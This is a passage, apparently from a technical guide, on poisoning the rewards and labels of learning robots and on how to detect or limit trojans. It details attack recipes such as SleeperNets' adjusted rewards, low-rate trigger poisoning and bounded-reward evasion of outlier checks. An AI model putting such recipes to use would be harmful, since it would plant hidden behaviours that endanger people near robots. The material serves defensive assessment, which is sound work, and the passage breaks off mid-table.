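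The researchers tested two search methods on 50 human comparisons of text. They defined a target policy by reversing seven of the labels, and both methods found exactly those seven. A policy trained with those labels reversed ended up about 19 times as far from one trained on the original labels as from the target. The test shows that an attacker can find a small set of labels that produces the target if one exists, but not that reversing seven labels in 50 is enough to teach any chosen behaviour. It did not involve robots or deep networks.

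Adding new comparisons appears to take more work. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) reports a theoretical analysis in which the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found in experiments with language models that added false comparisons could corrupt both the reward model and the model trained with it, and were hard to detect. Using separate data for the two models made the attack less effective.

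For robots, the greater risk may come when a company adapts a public detector to its own tasks. Liang and colleagues adapted Robometer with about 11,000 recordings, roughly 1% as many as in its original training set, which greatly improved its ranking of good and bad attempts. A small set with that much influence is an obvious target for poisoning, so an assessor should repeat the check after every update to the detector. The check can reveal a poisoned detector as well as a flawed one, provided the test attempts include the behaviour that the attacker wants to reward.

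## Checking a learned policy for hidden triggers

A policy can pass every test in ordinary scenes and still contain a trojan, a harmful behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. The trigger might be a patch in the camera image, an object on the table or an unusual posture of the robot. An assessor often receives the finished policy without its training data and has to judge it by its behaviour.

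### How false rewards teach a trojan

Suppose an attacker wants the bottle robot to open its gripper whenever a checkerboard patch appears in the corner of its camera image. In a small number of training steps, the attacker does three things:

1. Add the patch to the image that the learner receives.
2. Wait for the robot to act.
3. Replace the reward with +1 if the robot opened its gripper, and with −1 if it did anything else.

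At all other steps, the images and rewards are genuine, so the robot still learns to put bottles on the shelf. Ordinary images never contain the patch, so the network can learn a separate response to it without changing much else.

This recipe comes from TrojDRL (2019), one of the first trojan attacks on deep reinforcement learning. It targeted learners that played Atari video games. In the stronger of its two main versions, the attacker could also replace the learner's actions. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that TrojDRL poisoned 0.025% of the training data, or 250 steps in a million.

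Cui and colleagues cut this to 0.003%, or 30 steps in a million, by poisoning a step only if its value gap is among the largest seen so far. They also tune the patch so that learning to respond to it changes the network in much the same direction as learning the game. In four Atari games, the trigger produced the target action every time, while performance without the trigger stayed between 94% and 100% of normal. At the same low poisoning rates, TrojDRL's trigger worked 99% of the time in Pong but only 16% to 35% in the other three games.

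The low rate depended on extensive access. The attacker in BadRL edits observations and rewards, overrides some of the learner's actions, and practises in a simulator to estimate action values. Cui and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm. But Rathbun, Amato and Oprea object in *SleeperNets* (2024) that the attacker needs full access to the task, and that tuning the patch requires access to the policy network. The trigger worked less often when Cui and colleagues did not override the learner's actions.

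At BadRL's poisoning rate, an attacker would alter about 195 of the 6.5 million steps that Wang and colleagues' fleet records in four hours. Those 195 steps equal six and a half seconds of one robot's movement. But that fleet receives only one label per attempt, while these attackers change the reward for individual steps.

### Why fixed rewards can fail

A reward of +1 for the attacker's action is enough only if it makes that action worth more in total than anything else the robot could do. Suppose a robot earns rewards throughout a task and the discount factor is 0.9. Opening the gripper ends the attempt, while holding on to the bottle leads to a state worth 5. The table shows the total value of each choice when the trigger appears.

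| Rewards at the trigger | Open the gripper (target) | Keep hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at +1 and −1 | 1 | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Fixed at +3 and −3 | 3 | −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Adjusted for the future | 1 | (0 − 4.5) + 0.9 × 5 = 0 |

Tripling the fixed rewards solves the problem here, but Rathbun and colleagues prove that in some tasks no fixed reward is large enough. In their example, taking the target action at the start ends the episode, while the alternative lets the robot reach a place where it can take the target action repeatedly. If the trigger stays in view and the reward is c, ending the episode earns c. The alternative brings one penalty and then repeated rewards, for a total of −c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 8c. Raising c scales both totals equally, so the robot always prefers the alternative.

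Fixed rewards can also spoil the robot's normal behaviour. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a fast route or by one that takes a step longer. Each trigger adds a bonus, so a longer journey collects more of them. If the bonus is as large as the reward for arriving, the slow route becomes better once triggers appear in more than 1 − γ of steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9999, this threshold is 0.01%. TrojDRL's rate of 0.025% would exceed it, but BadRL's 0.003% would not. An operator might notice such a trojan because the robot takes longer than it should.

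SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting two rewards each time the trigger appears. V stands for the value of a state, the total future reward the robot can expect from it:

- reward at the trigger = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ · V(next state)
- reward one step earlier = original reward − γ · V(state with trigger) + γ · V(same state without trigger)

The first adjustment cancels out future rewards, so only the choice of action counts. The second stops the trigger from influencing what the robot does before the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rewards takes the target action whenever the trigger is present and remains the best policy for the original task when it is absent. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the values. In practice, the attacker estimates them after an episode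 ends, using the rewards that followed.

The attacker therefore needs to edit observations and rewards in finished recordings before the learner uses them, but doesn't have to change the actions. An insider who can alter a fleet's uploaded recordings would have much the same access.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the SleeperNets attack on six simulated tasks, including highway driving and robot navigation. The trigger worked 100% of the time in all six, and the policies earned at least 96.5% of the normal reward when it was absent. In the highway merging task, TrojDRL's trigger worked 57% of the time and BadRL's 0.2%, but the comparison used weaker versions of both attacks. Neither version changed the agent's actions, and BadRL used a hand-made patch. The cap on the share of steps SleeperNets could poison ranged from 0.005% to 0.5%, depending on the task. The actual rate fell as low as 0.0006%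 because the attacker paused whenever the trigger was working perfectly.

The navigation robot used 16 distance sensors to detect vases. Its trigger was a set of readings that showed vases on all four sides, although the simulated room contained only one. A check for impossible sensor readings would have caught this trigger.

The adjusted rewards have a weakness too, because they can become very large and a search for outliers might find them. In 2025 the same three researchers followed SleeperNets with Adversarial Inception, an attack that keeps its changes to the reward within set limits, according to *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). When Yu and colleagues test defences against this attack, they assume the attacker has complete control over training. They warn that rewards can look normal even while such a trojan is active.

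### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried TrojDRL's fixed rewards on 38 trojans in six simple tasks and found no single reward size that worked for all of them. Their own attacker raises the reward during training when the trigger isn't working and lowers it when normal performance falls behind.

The attacker also waits until normal learning is under way, because a trojan is easier to learn than the task and can keep the robot from learning the task. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training of Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, from the start, and its normal performance stayed near zero throughout.

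Across 11 tasks, UNIDOOR's trigger worked 85% of the time on average and normal performance was 94%, compared with 58% and 91% for TrojDRL's rewards. The attacker edits observations, actions and rewards in the stored training data. Editing the actions matters most for robots that move continuously, because they rarely make the exact movement the attacker wants, leaving little to reward. On three simulated robots, the trigger's success rate fell from 89% to 42% when the attacker didn't edit the actions.

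Ma and colleagues also tried to add trojans to already trained policies. A single trigger worked 75% of the time on average in six simple tasks, but only 33% of the time for a two-legged walker. They suggest that a network becomes harder to change as training goes on. Fleet robots that start from a trained policy may have some protection for the same reason.

An attacker may not need to edit observations during training. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker changes only the rewards in the learner's memory. The trigger is a state that occurs naturally but rarely, such as Hopper's head tilting by 3 to 4 degrees. The attacker first trains a normal policy, then defines a target policy that copies it except in the trigger state, where it takes an action that makes the robot fall. Two neural networks then search for small changes to the rewards that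 make the target policy best by a chosen margin. This is the same optimisation problem as for a stored dataset, but the task is too large for an exact solution.

The table shows how much reward the poisoned policies lost compared with normal ones.

| Margin | Hopper, no trigger | Hopper, trigger | Walker2D, no trigger | Walker2D, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.6% | 72.1% | 9.0% | 63.8% |
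| 0.25 | 6.7% | 85.0% | 4.6% | 71.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 82.3% | 25.6% | 84.9% |
| 4.0 | 19.4% | 78.5% | 23.9% | 89.2% |

With a margin of 0.5, Hopper lost only 2.18% of its reward without the trigger and 82.31% with it. But Walker2D lost a quarter of its reward at the same margin even without the trigger, so an attacker who can't try several settings might reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues activated the trojan by changing the head angle in the robot's observations. A push might have the same effect on a real robot.

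*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attacks world models, the networks some robots use to predict what each possible action would lead to. These robots choose their actions by comparing the predictions. The attacker trains a world model, hides a trojan in it and publishes it for others to use. The method changes the model's predictions directly instead of falsifying a learner's rewards. It also uses far more poisoned data than the earlier attacks, with the trigger present in 30% of the experience in the second stage of training.

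The trigger was a magenta sphere that appeared in the simulated camera view, so the attacker didn't have to edit any images once the model was in use. The compromised systems kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance when the sphere was absent. When the sphere was in view for about 16% of each episode, one system's success on two button-pushing tasks fell by 90%. Some agents kept moving as the attacker wanted after the sphere disappeared, and in a key-turning task the effect lasted until the end of the episode.

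### What the attacker has to control

Most of these attacks need more access than the false success labels in earlier sections.

| Attack | Needed during training | Needed to set off the trojan |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards; also actions in its stronger version | A change to the observation |
| BadRL | Observations, rewards and actions; a simulator; access to the policy network | A change to the observation |
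| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards in finished recordings | A change to the observation |
| UNIDOOR | Observations, actions and rewards in stored data | A change to the observation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rewards in the learner's memory | A rare state, or a false reading of one |
| TrojanWorld | The whole training of the world model | An object in the camera's view |

A bystander can't edit a robot's images or rewards, but may be able to place an object in front of its camera. If the object appears only when the bystander also interferes with the task, the robot could learn to connect the two. For example, someone might block the delivery robot's preferred corridor only on days when a certain poster hangs at the entrance. Every label would be correct, and the robot would learn to avoid the corridor when it sees the poster. This is an inference from how the robots learn. The closest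 evidence is the simulator attack described earlier, which planted a trojan without changing any rewards and then triggered it on a real Turtlebot and a Fetch robot.

The attacks in the table all ran in games or simulations. On a real robot, lighting and viewing angle would change how an object looks to the camera, which might make a trigger less reliable.

### Why ordinary performance tests miss trojans

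A performance test cannot reveal a trojan unless its scenes include the trigger. Ma and colleagues found that, without the trigger, trojaned policies visited nearly the same states as normal ones and showed similar activity inside their networks. In a simulated moon landing, a trojaned policy scored 238 without the trigger and −859 with it.

More test runs help only if the trigger can appear by chance. If a trigger appeared in one attempt in 1,000, a test of 120 attempts would miss it 89% of the time.

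Trying every possible trigger is impractical. In its image-based tasks, SleeperNets used a patch of 6 × 6 pixels in an image of 86 × 86. Even with only black and white pixels, such a patch could have about 69 billion patterns, and each pattern could appear in 6,561 positions.

### Why detectors for image classifiers transfer poorly

Researchers first studied trojans in image classifiers, and their detectors rely on features that a robot's policy may not have. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small pattern that pushes the classifier towards one answer. A robot that controls its joints continuously doesn't choose from a list of answers, and its trigger may be a series of events instead of a pattern in one image. Cui and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse failed to locate BadRL's trigger, and they think it failed because tuning the patch made the trojaned policy behave so much like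 a clean one.

Yu and colleagues compared several defences. The table shows average scores in the game Breakout, with TrojDRL's trojans, and win rates in a contest called You Shall Not Pass, where the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent. A dash means they give no result.

| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Contest, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 18% |
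| Neural Cleanse (for classifiers) | 253 | 23 | – |
| FeatureRE (for classifiers) | 450 | 31 | – |
| STRIP (for classifiers) | 477 | 445 | – |
| Ordinary retraining | 435 | 309 | 28% |
| BIRD (for reinforcement learning) | 478 | 404 | 44% |
| SHINE (for reinforcement learning) | 506 | 571 | 47% |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 48% |

STRIP worked well in Breakout, so a method made for classifiers can succeed against a simple patch. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE failed because they couldn't reconstruct the trigger accurately. Neural Cleanse also reduced the policy's normal score by almost half.

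Repairing a policy is risky too. Ma and colleagues tried a retraining method that removes trojans from classifiers by repeatedly changing the learning rate. The trojan weakened quickly, but normal performance collapsed and didn't recover. When Huang and colleagues adapted SHINE to a world model, normal performance fell by a third and the trigger still worked. Removing some of the network's less active parts cut the trigger's damage from 50% to 28%, but the trigger still worked while it was in view.

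### Watching for drift in a policy's actions

BehaviorGuard doesn't look for the trigger. Yu and colleagues argue that a trojaned policy has to keep its harmful action ready, which slightly distorts how it chooses actions even when the trigger is absent. Their method measures this distortion:

1. Run a clean policy and record the average probability μ of each action and its usual variation σ.
2. Run the suspect policy and calculate a drift score at every step.
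3. Combine the average score for the whole run with the share of steps whose scores are rare.
4. Flag the run if the result exceeds that of 95% of clean runs.

With p as the probability that the suspect policy gives an action, the drift score is

drift = ½ · sum over all actions of ((p − μ) / σ)²

Suppose a robot holding a bottle normally keeps its grip with probability 0.95 and lets go with probability 0.05, and both probabilities usually vary by 0.02. Probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07 give a drift score of 1. Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 give a score of 25, although the robot would still usually keep its grip.

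BehaviorGuard can also intervene while the policy is running. After five high scores in a row, it replaces about half of the policy's actions with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

In four Atari games, the detector scored above 0.90, where random guessing would score 0.5. It also did well against Adversarial Inception, where BehaviorGuard recovered all of the lost performance, SHINE 72%, and BIRD 64%. BehaviorGuard needed about 19 minutes of preparation, compared with almost seven hours for SHINE, and made the policy run about 18% slower.

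These results may not carry over to a fleet that learns online. The method needs a clean policy for comparison, which the buyer of a suspect policy may not have. If the comparison runs come from the trojaned policy itself, its distortion will look normal. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may need recalibration when a policy is updated, and a fleet that learns online updates its policy continually. The threshold also produces false alarms by design, flagging about 5% of clean runs, or about 50 in 1,000.

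The replacement action is a particular concern for physical robots because it depends only on how much time has passed, not on where the bottle or a nearby person is. Stopping safely would usually be a better response.

BehaviorGuard may also miss some trojans. It can't prevent harm that takes fewer than five steps. Yu and colleagues report less stable results for trojans that cause varied errors instead of one fixed action, and they leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work. The direction of the drift also depends on the task. Trojans made the scores more spread out in the Atari games but unusually uniform in a simulated sumo contest.

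### Searching for the trigger in a simulator

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for the trigger, which it treats as a series of moves by an opponent. It looks for the series that reduces the policy's reward the most. When the trigger is a patch in an image, each move is a choice of whether and where to place the patch.

Even short sequences of moves are too numerous to test one by one. Ten moves with five options each can combine in almost ten million ways. Plan2Cleanse uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries sequences in a simulator and concentrates on the most promising openings. It then replays the most damaging sequences to check that they work reliably. The tester must be able to run the policy in a simulator, but doesn't need access to its network, its training data or a clean copy.

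Once the search has found a trigger, the method can protect the policy without retraining it. When it detects moves close to the trigger, it uses the simulator to plan a safer action a few steps ahead.

Chen and colleagues report that the search found more than 99% of the triggers in a contest between simulated humanoids. In a simulated wireless network with well-hidden triggers, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points over earlier methods. The protection was less complete. It raised the win rate in the humanoid contest from 35% to 53%.

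The search can only find triggers that the simulator can reproduce. A simulator that doesn't include posters, for instance, can't reveal a trojan that responds to one. A search that finds nothing may also have stopped too soon. A sequence that lowers the reward doesn't always indicate a trojan, because a capable opponent can also defeat a policy that was never poisoned. The weakness is worth knowing about either way.

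Because the search looks for lost reward, it can also miss a trojan that does harm while completing the task. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack. In its example, a car normally drives around a hazard but drives straight through it when the trigger appears, and still reaches its goal and earns its reward. A robot with such a trojan could put every bottle on the shelf while swinging its arm too close to customers.

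An assessor can adapt the search by scoring each sequence on the harm it causes, such as collisions, excessive force or moving too close to people. The simulator should measure that harm directly. If a learned success detector supplies the score, the search will overlook any harmful behaviour that the detector mistakes for success.

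## Choosing learning methods and label checks that limit the damage

A developer who can't keep every attacker away from the reward can still limit the effect of false rewards on the policy. Some learning methods tolerate a certain number of false rewards. The developer can also train several policies on separate data, change what counts as success, or recheck a sample of the labels. Most of the learning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee holds only up to a limit on the attacker's changes, and the way of counting those changes differs from one guarantee to another.

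### Learners that allow for false rewards

A standard learner such as UCB is easy to mislead because it soon stops trying an option that looks bad. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker can do lasting damage by corrupting only the earliest episodes, which standard learners rely on for exploration.

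A more cautious learner assumes that up to C of its labels may be false. If the robot has tried an option n times, C false labels can move that option's average by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to the average before comparing options.

Suppose the bottle robot allows for 100 false labels and an attacker marks 100 successful placings as failures. The added 100/n exactly offsets the false labels, so placing still scores about 80% and the robot keeps doing it. But tossing gets the same bonus, so even without an attack, the robot keeps trying it until 0.3 + 100/n falls to 0.8, which takes about 200 tosses. Each toss yields on average half a success less than placing, so the robot loses about 100 successes by allowing for false labels. If the attacker instead marks 100 failed tosses as successes, the robot makes about 400 tosses and loses 200 successes.

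Tasks with several steps are harder to protect, especially if the attacker can also change the transitions. Lykouris and colleagues gave the first guarantee for this case. Their method runs several learners in parallel. The faster learners tolerate less corruption, and the slower ones correct their mistakes, so the developer doesn't need to know C.

Later work reduced the loss. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed one source of loss, and Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reached the best possible growth rate. The table shows the growth for T = 10,000 episodes, each worth at most 1. It leaves out constants and the size of the task, so it is useful for comparing growth rates but not for predicting actual losses.

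| Result | Growth of the loss | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 1,200 | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms* | √T + C² | 200 | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 110 | 200 | 1,100 |

The last row applies to tasks with a short list of states and actions. If the learner generalises through features, Wei and colleagues can match that row's loss only with a method that needs too much computation to be practical. Their practical method has a loss of about √((1 + C)T), or 3,160 for C = 1,000. Neither result covers the neural networks in fleet robots.

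The way they count C matters even more. Their attacker must choose the changes for an episode before seeing what the robot does, and C includes the largest change planned for any behaviour, even one the robot does not choose. An attacker who would mark every placing as a failure therefore adds 0.8 to C in every episode, or 8,000 over 10,000 episodes. Against UCB, that attacker has to flip only about 390 labels, as calculated earlier. So a guarantee that looks strong for C = 390 may give no protection against 390 false labels from an attacker who watches the robot first.

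For one-step tasks, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) covers an attacker who sees both the action and its true reward before changing anything. The developer must know the attacker's budget, C, and the resulting loss can grow in proportion to the number of features times C. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes the standard benchmark for such methods as a loss in which C is added, not multiplied by the length of training.

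In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) adapt Q-learning, the algorithm that earlier attacks targeted. Their learner keeps the past rewards for each action in each state and averages them in a way that limits the influence of the highest and lowest. It also rejects any average outside a range that narrows as experience accumulates. The remaining error grows with √ε, where ε is the probability that a reward is false, and they prove that no method can avoid an error of this order. Reducing false rewards a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, therefore reduces the error only tenfold.

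This method suits rewards that can take extreme values, but it does little for success labels. Suppose 100 tosses include 30 real successes and 20 failures falsely labeled as successes. Removing the 20 highest and 20 lowest labels leaves 30 labeled successes in 60, so the measured success rate stays at 50% when the true rate is 30%. The proof also assumes that the rewards an attacker can falsify are chosen at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses when to falsify them.

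### What no offline learner can recover

An attacker who can alter a stored dataset has time to choose which entries to corrupt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that some of the resulting loss in performance is unavoidable, even if the attacker changes only rewards.

If a log covers 50 combinations of situation and action, at least one combination has no more than 2% of the records. An attacker who can falsify 1% of all labels can therefore falsify half the labels in that combination, and might raise its recorded success rate from 25% to 75%. If another action in the same situation succeeds 50% of the time, the log now shows the worse action ahead by 25 percentage points. An unaltered log from a robot whose rare action does succeed 75% of the time would look the same. Whichever action the learner picks, its success rate will be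 25 points lower than it could have been in one of the two cases.

In general, the unavoidable loss grows in proportion to

number of features × steps per episode × share of records altered

If an attacker alters 1% of the records, there is no useful worst-case guarantee for a task with 100 or more features. Collecting more data helps only if the attacker's share of the records shrinks, as it does when the attacker can alter only a fixed number of them. Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, give less weight to records where the learner is uncertain, and the loss from a fixed amount of tampering is then inversely proportional to the number of recorded episodes. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) reports the same pattern for learners that model the effects of their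 actions.

Ye and Yang's method requires knowing the total amount of tampering. Zhang and colleagues show why this knowledge can be necessary. Suppose a delivery robot's log has 990 runs on route A, half of them successful, and ten runs on route B, all labelled successes. Either B always works, or it never works and someone changed all ten labels. A learner that performs well on honest data has to choose B. If the labels are false, all its deliveries then fail, when half would have succeeded on A. Only someone who knows that 1% of the labels may be false has reason to doubt the results for B.

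A robot that can still collect data can limit this damage by trying both routes equally often. False labels on 1% of all new runs can then shift B's measured success rate by at most two percentage points. It is therefore worth running a rarely tried behaviour many more times under supervision before letting a robot adopt it.

### Training many policies and letting them vote

*COPA* uses the fact that a false recording can spoil only the policies that train on it.

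1. A fixed rule assigns each recording to one of, say, 50 parts. In the Atari tests, the rule adds up all the pixel values in the recording.
2. The developer trains a separate policy on each part.
3. At every step, the 50 policies vote on the action.

Suppose 38 policies vote to hold a bottle and 12 vote to release it. An attacker who controls 12 of the 38 can narrow the vote to 26 against 24, but needs a thirteenth to force a tie. The rule assigns recordings to parts by their images alone, so a recording with a false label stays in the same part and can spoil only one policy. Twelve false labels therefore can't change this action. If the attacker also replaces the images, the new recording may land in a different part and spoil a second policy, so the action is guaranteed to survive only six replacements. For this reason, *COPA* counts each replacement as two changes.

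The researchers tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on Highway, a driving simulator. The table shows results for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm.

| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of changes a decision can survive | 16.8 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Score with ordinary training | 12.0 | 97.6 | 28.9 |
| Score with voting | 11.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 |

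The Freeway dataset contains 121,892 recordings, so even the most secure decisions could withstand changes to only about 0.02% of them. The figure for Breakout was 0.01%. Breakout scores also varied widely between runs, so it is uncertain how much voting lowers them.

Adding up votes over the last four steps raised the Freeway score to 11.7, because the right action there rarely changes between steps. In Breakout it lowered the score to 15.0. A version that chooses the number of steps as it goes took 79 seconds to play up to 1,000 steps of Freeway, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy. That is about 79 milliseconds per step, while a robot that acts 30 times a second has 33 milliseconds for each action. Running the policies in parallel would narrow the difference.

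*COPA* can also put a lower bound on the total reward. It follows every sequence of actions that an attacker with a given limit could cause and takes the lowest total. The number of sequences grows so quickly that the researchers stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. They covered Highway in full, since its episodes last only 30 steps. The calculation also assumes that an action always has the same result, which isn't true of a real gripper.

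For a fleet, the developer could split the recordings by robot instead of by pixel values. Someone who controls every label at one station would then spoil only one vote. This is an inference from the method, and it works only if the attacker can't forge the station's name on a recording. It might also reduce performance more, since each policy would learn from only one robot's work. If 1,000 attempts were divided evenly among 50 policies, each would get 20.

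Voting doesn't help when all parts of the training data contain the same error. If a camera classifier labels half-inserted memory cards as successes in every part, all 50 policies learn to leave cards half inserted.

### Limiting the influence of each recording

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a technique called differential privacy, which researchers developed to keep personal data from showing in published results. It adds random noise during training so that no small group of recordings can change the policy much. Unlike the voting method, it can handle continuous movements and actions with uncertain results. Apart from a small correction, the guarantee is

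reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) × reward without poisoning

ε grows with the number of altered recordings and shrinks as the developer adds noise. The policy keeps at least 90% of its reward at ε = 0.1 and at least half at ε = 0.69.

Liu and colleagues report that their policies keep at least half their reward with 7.17% of the recordings poisoned in Freeway and 2.05% in Breakout. They give the corresponding figures for *COPA* as 0.008% and 0.0075%. Much of this difference arises because Liu and colleagues used much smaller datasets, with 976 recordings for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. Measured in recordings, the limit rose from about 10 to 70 in Freeway and from about 16 to 75 in Breakout. That is still a clear advance, and it covers full-length games.

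The noise lowers performance. In Half-Cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, the average score fell from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on the noise level. In Breakout, the highest noise level lowered DQN's score from 385 to 268 and that of another algorithm, C51, from 389 to 103. Because the loss varies by algorithm, a developer would need to test the method on the actual learner before relying on it.

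A guarantee about total reward doesn't rule out harm that reduces that reward only slightly. The methods in both papers also certify individual actions, so a developer can check the moments that matter most for safety.

Both methods' guarantees depend on how many recordings the attacker alters, not on how much each one changes. The attack by Qiu and colleagues spreads many small changes over the dataset, so it could alter far more recordings than either guarantee covers.

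### Reasoning back from a frugal attacker

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead by a chosen margin. They set no limit on how large that change can be. Every option the attacker had to push down ends up exactly that margin behind the target, which leaves a trace of the attack.

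Suppose the attacker wants the bottle robot to toss bottles and chooses a margin of 0.1. The smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers the reward for placing and raises the reward for tossing by the same amount.

| Action | True average reward | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Toss | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 |

The defender sees only the last column, where the reward for placing is exactly 0.1 less than the reward for tossing. If someone tampered with the rewards, the true reward must be 0.5 plus some amount for placing and 0.6 minus the same amount for tossing. The defender doesn't know the amount, but it cancels out if the robot splits its time equally between placing and tossing, so the robot earns 0.55 on average. It would earn 0.3 without the defence and 0.8 with the true rewards, so the defence recovers half the loss.

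In tasks with many steps, the defender finds the best such mixture by solving a linear optimisation problem. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In tests on a navigation task with nine states and a grid with 18, the policy clearly outperformed the attacker's whenever the defender's guess at the margin was high enough.

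If the defender's guess of the attacker's margin is too low, the defence has no effect and the robot adopts the target policy. An attacker can exploit this with only slightly larger changes to the rewards. In the bottle example, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 increases each change from 0.3 to 0.35. But a very high guess does harm when there is no attack. With honest rewards, placing scores 0.5 higher than tossing, and a defender who suspects margins that large would make the robot toss half its bottles, which lowers its success rate from 80% to 55%.

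The defence also depends on knowing the exact margins. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the defence performed worse because it no longer identified all the suppressed options. Averages of success labels always contain such noise. With 100 attempts at an 80% success rate, the average typically varies by four percentage points, so a margin of 0.1 would be hard to detect.

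### Making the unwanted behaviour earn less

As earlier sections showed, a larger value gap forces an attacker to make a larger change to any single reward, and it also helps an honest learner. With a gap of 0.1 between the best and second-best policies, the result of Wei and colleagues can replace the √T term in the loss with 1/0.1. Over 10,000 episodes, this reduces that term from 100 to 10, while the part of the loss that depends on C stays the same.

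A larger penalty for failure, like the one Amin and colleagues used on physical robots, achieves little, because a false label then removes a larger penalty. With success labels, changing what counts as success makes more sense. If the shop counts a tossed bottle as a failure even when it lands upright, the success rate of tossing falls from 30% to 0% and the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.8. In a log with 100 tosses and many more placings, an attacker would then need 81 false successes instead of 51.

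The stricter rule has a larger effect on a robot that learns online. In the earlier calculation for UCB, the rule would make an attack that otherwise needs about 920 false labels fail even with 400,000.

The rule takes more work to apply, because the person or model that issues the label has to watch the whole attempt. If the rule is so strict that almost every attempt fails, the labels give the robot very little information. Someone who controls the labels can ignore the rule, but a reviewer who watches the video can see that the label is wrong.

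### Rechecking a sample of labels

An audit compares randomly chosen labels with recordings of the attempts. If a share p of the labels is false and the reviewer checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false label is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% of the labels false, 300 checks find at least one about 95% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049.

| Share of labels that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 300 checks |
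|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | about 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 26% |

These figures assume a reviewer who never misses a false label. If the reviewer misses one in five, detecting a 1% share of false labels takes about 375 checks.

Checking a random sample of labels works poorly when the false ones are all in one rare situation, and the lower bound for offline learners suggests an attacker should put them there. In the route example, 16 false labels among 100 runs on route B reversed the robot's choice, however many runs it had made on route A. If the whole log holds 100,000 runs, 300 random checks have a 5% chance of finding at least one of the 16. Randomly checking 20 of the 100 runs on route B raises that chance to 98%.

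Developers can decide how many labels to check based on how much loss they will accept. Suppose false labels make a robot prefer an option whose true success rate is 15 percentage points lower than another's. If the learner compares success rates, the attacker must have falsified at least 15% of one option's labels, or shares of both that add up to at least 15%. Checking 20 labels from each option finds at least one false label about 95% of the time. Smaller differences take fewer false labels to hide, so the same detection rate requires 60 checks per option for a five-point difference and 150 for a two-point difference. These numbers don't depend on the length of the log. Deep networks don't simply compare averages, so for them the calculation is only a starting point.

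This is another reason to prefer wide value gaps, because reversing a clear preference takes more false labels, which are easier to find. However, checking labels takes time. With two options in each of 50 situations, 20 checks per option come to 2,000. Even 300 checks take 20 hours if each attempt lasts four minutes and the reviewer watches all of it. It makes sense to begin with choices that could cause harm and have few records.

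A false label may come from an attacker or from an honest person who pressed the wrong button. Honest mistakes are likely to be spread over stations and behaviours, while an attacker's labels tend to favour one behaviour. A reviewer who finds a false label should therefore check more labels from the same station and situation.

An audit also has to happen before the learner uses the labels. In Wang and colleagues' fleet, a recording can affect all 16 robots within minutes. The developer can hold back new recordings until the reviewer has checked a sample, which delays learning, or keep earlier versions of the policy and critic and return to one if the audit fails. Neither measure helps against staged scenes, because their labels are correct.

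### Comparing the costs

The evidence for the first four methods in the table comes from proofs, games and simulations, not physical robots.

| Method | Cost when nobody attacks | What defeats it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that allows for C false rewards | More attempts at poor options | More tampering than C, counted as the proof requires | Proofs, mostly for small or linear tasks |
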